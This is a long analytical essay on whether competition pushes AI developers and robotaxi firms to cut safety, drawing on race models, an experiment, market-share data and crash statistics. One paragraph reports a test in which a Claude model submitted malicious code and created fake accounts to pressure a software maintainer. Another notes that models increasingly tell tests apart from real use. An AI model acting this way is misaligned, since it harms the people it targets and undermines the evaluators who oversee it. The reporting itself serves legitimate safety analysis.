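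Real releases fall short of that. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, some research stays private, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the calculation leaves out harm from people who misuse what the labs publish. Releasing an AI model's weights does not necessarily slow the race, since the weights need not reveal how to build the next model.

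Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary commitments on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, and concludes that it will not slow the race. This follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, because the labs choose their speed freely and the accord does not limit it. Gan's calculation for a safety requirement is more informative. If every lab in the model had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The fall would be larger if the labs did not respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same safety requirement and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 per cent.

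The precise figures deserve little weight. If the takeoff took less than about 13 months or the danger at full speed were below about 12 per cent, no reward for arriving early could make the imposed research share an equilibrium. Labs in the model also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, cannot change their research share once chosen, and face no further danger afterwards. The order of the table's rows is more believable than the gaps between them, although Gan shows that extra labs could each do less research if every new lab brought its own danger.

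### What if the customers pay for safety?

Unlike the models discussed so far, the one in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) has customers who would pay more for a safer product. One AI provider supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine. The agency will therefore pay for extra safety training, either by doing the training itself or through the fee it agrees with the provider.

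Competition raises spending on safety in one respect. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. Part of its gain is their loss, so the agencies together spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. In one example, four agencies offer moderately similar services, and accident costs halve whenever safety data doubles. Each agency ends up with about 41 per cent more safety data than would maximise joint profits.

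Yet stronger competition can mean less safety overall, because each agency sells less and so has less to gain from avoiding accidents. Under the same assumptions, moving from two agencies to four reduces the safety data behind each agency's chatbot by about an eighth if the agencies pay for the extra training. The provider may also spend too little on safety, because its work benefits every agency but it captures only part of that benefit when bargaining over fees.

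Tsoy suggests minimum safety standards, fines and subsidies as remedies, but warns that a very strict standard could make businesses give up the model or drive the provider out of the market.

This is compatible with Gan, because the harms are different. Tsoy considers everyday errors that hurt the business that bought the model, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. In the earlier lock-in model, the buyer's share of the benefit from safety (q) would be close to 1 for chatbot errors that embarrass the agency using it, and close to 0 for a disaster that would hit everyone. Tsoy's main model also has only one AI provider, so it contains no race to build better models. A real developer could have good commercial reasons to make its chatbot accurate and polite while racing to build capabilities whose dangers no customer pays to avoid.

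### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play Han's game. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 choices. Each participant played a company competing against one other company, and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. The payoffs for each round are in the earlier table. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development by 1.5 steps.

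Each race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level. A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the company had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the participant's group.

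Before collecting any data, the researchers had registered two main predictions. One was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. The other was that people with more appetite for risk, as measured by a choice between gambles, would play unsafe more often. The data supported neither. Unsafe play in the 60 and 90 per cent groups was almost identical. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, does seem to have played unsafe more often than either. (One figure caption has this the wrong way round, but the test statistics and coefficients agree.)

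The prize may explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe ties and gets 50 + 9 = 59. A player who plays unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and gets 100 + 10.4 = 110.4. Even in the most dangerous group, one unsafe round in nine carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, so the expected payoff is about 99. A little unsafe play was therefore an excellent bet in every group, even for people who did not like risk.

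When the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people who had just played safe and were in an average position were more likely to play unsafe next if their rival had just played unsafe. The coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which would raise a 50 per cent chance of unsafe play to about 65 per cent. In the type of model the researchers had preregistered, the coefficient is only 0.282 (p = 0.057), so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

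The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each additional step of lead was associated with less unsafe play (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), which would lower a 50 per cent chance of playing unsafe to about 43 per cent. This result depends on adjusting for people's first-round choices. Without that adjustment, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113). The association also reverses for people who had just played unsafe against a safe rival. An additional term of 0.466 brings their coefficient to +0.17, so those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more inclined to play unsafe again. People who began with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later (coefficient 0.217, p < 0.1).

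Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these findings are exploratory and do not isolate cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything both players did before. They also simulate a population whose members copy successful strategies. The simulation reproduces the broad differences between the groups, but it fits best when copying is nearly random. In that version, a player comparing two strategies adopts the one that earns 10 points more only about 52% of the time, so the good fit is weak evidence of how the participants reasoned.

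Given the game's incentives, people often responded to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, a response that the theoretical models assume but do not observe. The result is much weaker evidence about how often AI companies would do the same, because companies have boards, customers, regulators and reputations, and they decide over months with far more at stake. The setbacks in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not test whether people would endanger others to win.

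The experiment also cannot show how much competition itself reduces safety, because every participant had a rival. Measuring that would require a comparison group that developed the same technology alone, with the same payoffs for speed and the same risk of a setback.

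## Have the more cautious chatbot makers lost customers?

AI companies have no such comparison group either, but they do have sales figures, and several have at some point held back a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers can lose market share by doing extra testing. Customers have now had four years to confirm this prediction of displacement by switching to faster rivals.

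### Which developers count as cautious?

Nobody has reliably measured how much harm one chatbot does per use compared with another, so any ranking has to be based on how careful the companies seem to be. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published grades from a panel of outside experts in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got a D or lower. Earlier that year SaferAI, a French nonprofit that scores risk management, gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18.

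These scores separate Anthropic fairly clearly from xAI but barely from OpenAI. They also depend more on a company's policies and research than on the harm its models do, so a good score doesn't show that a company has the safer design.

Some insiders don't think any leading developer is safe. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

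Anthropic, the top-ranked company, has also had a model misbehave in testing. In July 2026 its Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which was running the test with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. A company can therefore be called more cautious only in comparison with a particular rival at a particular time.

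### The chatbots that stayed in the laboratory

The cleanest test came in 2022, when two companies had chatbots they had chosen not to release and a third went ahead.

Google announced its LaMDA model in May 2021. Two of the engineers behind it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public use it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives turned them down, saying at least once that the chatbot didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left that year and founded Character.AI. In August 2022, Google opened only a restricted demonstration of LaMDA.

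Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it had used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company was holding back a stronger model, GPT-4, which it had finished training that August and then tested for about six months. According to the New York Times, some OpenAI executives worried that rivals would release a chatbot first, so the company released one based on an older model.

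The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March, about three and a half months after ChatGPT's launch, and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, a week later.

Google had commercial reasons for caution as well as safety ones. At a staff meeting in December 2022, CNBC reported, its managers said that a mistake would damage Google's reputation more than a small start-up's. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a good chatbot might replace search. Anthropic's motive is easier to identify. It waited because it didn't want to accelerate the race, but no one showed that Claude was less harmful than ChatGPT at the time. So although the 2022 delays are good evidence of what companies lose by waiting, they don't establish much about whether safer designs lose customers.

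Google then gave up some of its caution. In January 2023, the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and create a "green lane" for faster reviews. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees who tried Bard before its launch had pleaded with the company to hold it back, and that one had called it "a pathological liar". Google acted like the maker of the Ward in the heater town, which saw the Dash selling and shortened its own tests. The evidence for this abandonment is stronger than the evidence that Google lost customers for good.

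### Consumers stayed with ChatGPT

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app, Bard's successor, for the third quarter of that year. The real gap was wider than these figures suggest, because a monthly count includes people who use an app only once or twice. Outside estimates put Claude's audience at a small fraction of either. The financial journalist 董 reported in *政府“禁令”反成“背书”？*, using data from the research firm Sensor Tower, that OpenAI was still far ahead in consumer use in June 2026.

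Timing looks like a main cause of that lead. ChatGPT became the chatbot that people knew by name, and for several months they had few others to try. But Anthropic was a small company in 2022 and might not have had enough computers to serve 100 million people. It later concentrated on businesses. Google was able to close much of the gap by putting Gemini on phones and in products that people already used, which a smaller cautious firm could not have done.

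### Businesses moved to Claude

The business market looks different. Ramp, which issues company payment cards and handles bills, reports every month what share of its American customers pay each AI developer. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* puts the October 2025 shares at 14.3 per cent for Anthropic and 35.8 per cent for OpenAI. By January 2026, Anthropic had reached 19.5 per cent, while OpenAI was almost unchanged at 35.9 per cent (Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*).

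The month in which Anthropic took the lead depends on the method. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI* (2026) put it in April, when Anthropic had 34.4 per cent and OpenAI 32.3. A month later Ramp changed its method to capture more of what businesses spend on the two companies, as it explained in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*. Working back from the monthly changes it gave then, OpenAI was still slightly ahead in April and lost the lead in May. These are the shares under the newer method, in per cent of businesses:

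| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April (worked back) | 38.5 | 39.6 | −1.1 |
| May | 41.0 | 39.5 | 1.5 |
| June | 42.4 | 39.5 | 2.9 |
| July | 43.5 | 39.7 | 3.8 |
| August | 43.8 | 39.8 | 4.0 |
| October | 44.8 | 40.6 | 4.2 |

The June figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*.

In August several outlets nevertheless reported that OpenAI was catching up (for example, Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). They used a different measure, the growth in spending by businesses that connect their own software to a model and pay for each *token*, a short piece of text. So far in the third quarter, that spending had risen by 82 per cent for OpenAI and 76 per cent for Anthropic, according to the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC. It was the first time in the period charted that OpenAI had grown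 faster.

Ramp published the growth rates without the amounts, so they don't show which company gained more money. If Ramp's customers had been spending $100 million on Anthropic and $60 million on OpenAI, growth of 76 and 82 per cent would have raised those amounts to $176 million and $109 million, and Anthropic's lead would have grown from $40 million to $67 million. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), found that token spending again rose faster for OpenAI in October, by 2.1 per cent against 0.5 for Anthropic.

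Ramp's sample covers more than 70,000 businesses, but it is not typical. Many are technology companies, and Kitson notes that the sample leaves out large corporations that manage their expenses through other firms, such as American Express. One reader of Ramp's April letter objected that most of the thousands of corporate accounts he dealt with used Microsoft Copilot. Adoption also varies with funding. *Anthropic is close to overtaking OpenAI* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of Ramp's customers with venture capital pay for AI, compared with 45 per cent of those with neither venture capital nor private equity.

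The index also counts a firm with one subscription the same as a firm that spends millions. According to Kharazian, 1 per cent of businesses supply 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from business. But Anthropic also leads in total revenue. Latin Post's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026) gives annualised sales for April of $30 billion for Anthropic and about $24 billion to $25 billion for OpenAI. By the summer the figures were $65 billion and just over $40 billion, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Willison (2026). OpenAI's total includes many consumer ChatGPT subscriptions, so Anthropic's lead in business revenue was probably larger.

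Anthropic did not grow mainly by taking customers from OpenAI. Between April and October, Anthropic's share rose by 6.3 percentage points and OpenAI's by 1 point. In the spring, 52 per cent of the businesses that paid either company paid both (Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026)), and switching between them is easy.

The developer with the best safety scores, which had also kept its first chatbot off the market, now leads among American businesses. A cautious developer can therefore succeed commercially. But SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, grew fastest in October, rising 2.2 points to 6.3 per cent of businesses. As xAI, it had come last in SaferAI's scoring and received a D from the Future of Life Institute. Its poor safety record does not seem to have put these customers off.

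### Were they buying safety?

Coding explains more of Anthropic's rise than safety does. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and programmers thought highly of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Ramp listed OpenAI's coding agent among the threats to Anthropic's lead when it improved and cost less.

An AI model that follows instructions and admits mistakes is safer, and it is also better for programmers, who want code that works. Tsoy's model predicts that businesses will pay for this kind of safety because they bear the cost of the errors. Some of Anthropic's safety work may therefore have helped its sales without any customer thinking of it as safety.

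Customers have also moved because of price. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the effective price of a million tokens fell 41 per cent from its March peak, to $0.68, and that some businesses had made cheaper models the default for all staff. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by 80 per cent. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that Anthropic was meanwhile taking a hard line on discounts, which gave OpenAI an opening.

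### A model with heavier safeguards

Anthropic may have lost sales because of its safeguards in one case. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. In June it released Fable 5 to everyone. Fable was a similar model with extra guardrails, and it switched users to an older model when it detected possible misuse, as Masnick (2026) explains.

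Three days later the US government barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model, and Anthropic shut off access to both. Masnick writes that the government acted because Amazon had reported a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round the guardrails. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed that month and then recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026), a Financial Times story. Like de Havilland with the Comet, Anthropic lost those sales because a regulator judged that its product was not safe enough, not because it had been too cautious.

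Fable came back in July and sold less than expected. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* found that it made up 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of what they spent there, so a Fable token cost about twice as much as Anthropic's other tokens. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25 per cent of OpenAI's tokens. Fable's share of spending on Anthropic was still about 11 per cent in late August, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026).

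Kharazian blamed Fable's price and a government rule that made Anthropic keep its users' data for 30 days. Anthropic's next model, Opus 5, cost half as much, did not require the data to be kept, and set off its safety filters about 85 per cent less often (West Virginia University, 2026). Within weeks businesses were spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable. This fits both explanations, but because Anthropic changed the price and the safeguards together, we can't tell which of them customers had disliked. Fable was also meant for unusually demanding work, so it might have sold modestly anyway.

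Limiting access to Mythos did Anthropic little visible harm. Its share of businesses rose every month from April to August. Anthropic's lead probably helped, because customers who could not get Mythos had no obviously better model to buy elsewhere. Waiting is probably riskier for a company that is behind, since its customers can already switch to a better model.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

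In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label stops companies that do business with the Pentagon from using Anthropic's technology, and officials normally reserve it for firms tied to foreign adversaries (Fortune (2026)). President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI quickly agreed to supply the department instead. OpenAI said its deal contained similar limits.

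Anthropic lost a customer over a safety limit. The contract was worth $200 million, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised sales by April. Anthropic told the court that the "supply chain risk" label could cost it billions of dollars (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026)) and cited private clients that were already pausing or reducing contracts (Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is not a "supply chain risk" according to a federal judge*). It had an interest in making the damage sound large, but some of those clients presumably did hesitate.

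Anthropic gained more customers than it lost. Its best month on record for business adoption was the month it received the label, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s latest feud with the Trump admin may actually help it* (2026). By Ramp's older method, Anthropic's share rose from 19.5 per cent in January to 30.6 per cent in March, while OpenAI's fell from 35.9 to 35.2 per cent. Claude also reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

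Some people clearly admired the refusal, but the boom had begun before it, and Anthropic had released a new Opus model in early February. Kharazian's less flattering explanation is that a quarrel with the government gives a model an "aura" of power. The refusal also didn't restrict most buyers, because an accounting firm has no wish to build autonomous weapons. The episode shows that a safety limit can be good publicity when it binds somebody else, but it is little evidence of whether businesses would accept a limit on their own use.

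The government's position later weakened. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after imposing it (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). In her view, the Pentagon had punished the company for "arrogance" (Huamani (2026), in *Judge*). By September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was describing Anthropic as "back on the right side" (Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*). But a second case was still pending in Washington, and the Pentagon was still moving to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk.

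### Have developers shortened their tests?

Market shares don't show whether developers have abandoned caution. The best evidence that developers have cut their tests concerns OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. A member of the team responsible said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful for staff but that it had not cut corners.

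In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week for their safety checks, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That is plausible, since a computer can run in an hour a set of questions that once took a team days, but it can't so easily replace a person who spends two months looking for dangers nobody had thought of.

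Cutting testing time would matter more now because testing has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a quick check can miss dangerous abilities. They also report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This counts against a general collapse of standards. So far there is evidence, mostly from anonymous sources, that particular launches were rushed, but the record does not show a steady decline across the industry.

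### What the safety frameworks say about rivals

Several developers have also written competition into their own rules. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents have changed as follows:

| Document | What the company would do about a rival |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building AI as capable as people, and help it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first version (December 2023) | No exception for what rivals do |
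| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Possibly lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 (September 2023) | Loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading for imminent catastrophe, and in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.0 (October 2024) | Possibly lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
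| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do |

Both companies have added an exception for ordinary competitors, Anthropic six months before OpenAI. OpenAI promises to confirm that the danger has really changed, publicly announce any adjustment to its safeguards, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival in question. Anthropic's version 2.0 required less of the safeguards themselves, but it committed the company to acknowledging how much risk AI systems posed, including its own, and to pressing the US government to regulate.

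Version 3.0 went further by relaxing Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Time magazine reported that the company would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic made this change in the same month that it refused the Pentagon, so a company can keep its limits on how customers use its models while loosening its rules on when to build them. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework likewise says that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

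A clause of this kind is not necessarily harmful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep to the safe speed partly because each knows that if it sped up, the other would too. But that threat works by costing the firm that speeds up first money. If OpenAI weakened its protections against biological misuse because a rival had none, the rival would lose little, and the public would bear the extra risk.

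Who counts as a rival also matters. If three developers' safeguards rate 9, 7 and 2 out of 10, and the two more careful developers only have to stay above the least careful one, both could drop to 3 and still keep that part of the promise. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met the condition while losing customers to a competitor.

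## Did the slower robotaxi developers lose?

Robotaxi developers have less freedom than chatbot makers to judge their own safety. When a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, crashes in the United States, its operator must report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Researchers who also know the mileage can calculate harm per mile, a measure that nobody has for chatbots. Permits are public too. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) explains that a company in California must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can operate commercially. A second state agency decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

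The companies also expanded at visibly different speeds, which makes robotaxis the clearest AI case of a careful developer competing with faster ones. Waymo, the careful developer, is well ahead so far, and two faster companies have left the business.

### How Uber and Cruise dropped out

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber stopped its tests for nine months, and in December 2020 it sold its self-driving division to Aurora, a start-up.

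Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 and soon expanded to Phoenix, Austin and Houston. On 10 August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet there.

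On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise halted its driverless cars everywhere two days later. GM, Cruise's majority owner, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

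Some evidence suggests that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than Waymo's. Chen and Shladover counted crashes in San Francisco up to August 2023. Driverless Waymos had 14 crashes in about 995,000 miles, or 14.1 per million, while driverless Cruise cars had 44 in about 727,000 miles, or 60.5 per million. Chance is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap, though with so few crashes the true ratio could be from about two to eight. The two companies may also have driven at different hours and on different streets. Most of the crashes were minor, and only two, both involving Cruise, caused injuries.

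Cruise had published a much more flattering comparison, claiming 65 per cent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. It used a human rate of about 65 crashes per million miles, whereas Uber drivers in San Francisco reported only 15.5. The Uber drivers probably left out some minor crashes, but Chen and Shladover give reasons to think Cruise's human rate was too high.

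### Where Waymo, Tesla and Zoox stand

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. After a slow start, weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By September 2026, Waymo was giving about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). It was open to the public in 14 cities by then, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

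Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat, and began removing the monitors in January 2026. On 3 September it added the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| First driverless rides for the public | 2020 | 2026 |
| Fleet in late 2026 | 4,488 | about 1,000 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million by June 2026 | nearly 2 million by September 2026 |
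| Paid driverless rides in California | Allowed | Not allowed |

Tesla does not disclose its fleet size, so the figure of 1,000 is NHTSA's estimate. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, suspects that it includes registered cars that are not yet in service. By June, volunteers tracking the cars had counted only a few dozen active ones. Miles driven are therefore a better guide to market share than fleet size. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California, more than 16 times the distance Tesla's driverless cars had covered in all locations since January.

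Amazon's Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and may also charge for driverless rides in California. It doesn't publish its mileage, so its market share is hard to estimate.

Robotaxis still compete mainly with human drivers. The research firm YipitData estimated that Waymo had 27 per cent of ride-hailing spending within its San Francisco service area in April 2025.

### How much safer are Waymo's cars than people?

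Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It compares Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with police-reported crash rates for human drivers in the same cities and on the same types of road. Waymo's rate of injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). Its rate was not significantly higher for any of the 11 types of crash.

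Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles. These are some of its counts of crashes in which anyone was hurt:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

The smallest improvement here is in rear-end crashes, which a careful car can't always prevent because the driver behind may be at fault.

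Outsiders have reached similar conclusions. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where they had driven few miles, it was 3 per cent higher. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, partly because nearly half the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty. There were no fatal crashes, but at human rates we'd expect only about one in that distance.

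Insurance records also support this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues found. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's own San Francisco rate, 0.67, is still 47 per cent below the lower benchmark.

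### Is Tesla less safe than Waymo?

Nobody can yet answer this question properly, because NHTSA requires crash reports but not mileage, and only Waymo regularly publishes its driverless miles by city. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all operators, but that comparison can't show which operators crash more often.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post by a Tesla critic, counts 24 crashes by Tesla's driverless cars up to September, or about 12 per million miles. Waymo reported 6.0 crashes per million miles in California that quarter. California counts any contact, however slight, whereas NHTSA has left out many of the most minor crashes since June 2025, so the difference in definitions probably favours Tesla. But the cars drove in different cities, and 24 crashes is a small sample.

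Tesla's mileage suggests that its robotaxis have become safer, contrary to another claim in the post's title. They had about nine crashes in roughly their first 380,000 driverless miles, up to late July, and 15 in the next 1.6 million, so the rate fell from about 24 per million miles to under 10.

Tesla's own statements don't settle the matter either. In July, the company's head of AI claimed "zero notable incidents" in those 380,000 miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Motorhead counted six crashes in May and June alone, so the claim depends on what counts as notable. The Cybercab then crashed eight times in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified the Cybercab and considering whether to investigate a complaint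 that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has had safety failures too. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after more than a dozen incidents in which they entered closed construction zones on freeways (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). In November it issued two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One again concerned closed freeway lanes, which suggests that the first fix was incomplete. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries.

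These failures are compatible with a low crash rate. Every Waymo runs much the same software, so one mistake can affect the whole fleet even if it rarely hurts anyone.

The construction-zone problem also provides a rare measure of how many rides a company loses by being cautious. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Its California rides fell from a peak of 330,400 a week in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to a record in September after freeway service resumed. The pause may not explain the whole dip, but it evidently did no lasting damage. Waymo faced little threat from a faster robotaxi company at the time, since Tesla could not charge for driverless rides in the state.

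### Why did Waymo come out ahead?

State permits have had a large, direct effect on robotaxi market shares, whatever riders thought about safety. California removed Cruise from San Francisco within weeks of the October crash, much as the British government had grounded the Comet. The state still keeps Tesla out of a market that accounts for 55 per cent of Waymo's driverless miles. Tesla launched in Texas, where the rules were looser.

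California could act early because a robotaxi's failures are easy to see. They happen on public streets, in view of the car's own cameras and often of witnesses. Cruise had only a few hundred cars when it lost its permits, so few people depended on them, and its riders could switch to another app without losing anything.

Waymo also had an owner willing to wait: Google and its parent company, Alphabet, paid for 11 years of work before the public could ride without a driver. A rich owner was not enough, since GM was rich too and gave up after eight years. Another developer, Argo AI, had no crash like Uber's or Cruise's, but Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it in October 2022, while it was still testing. Ford had decided that a profitable driverless service was too far away. Slower developers can fail like this before they have a service to sell, and such failures attract less attention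 than a crash.

### Was Waymo ever behind?

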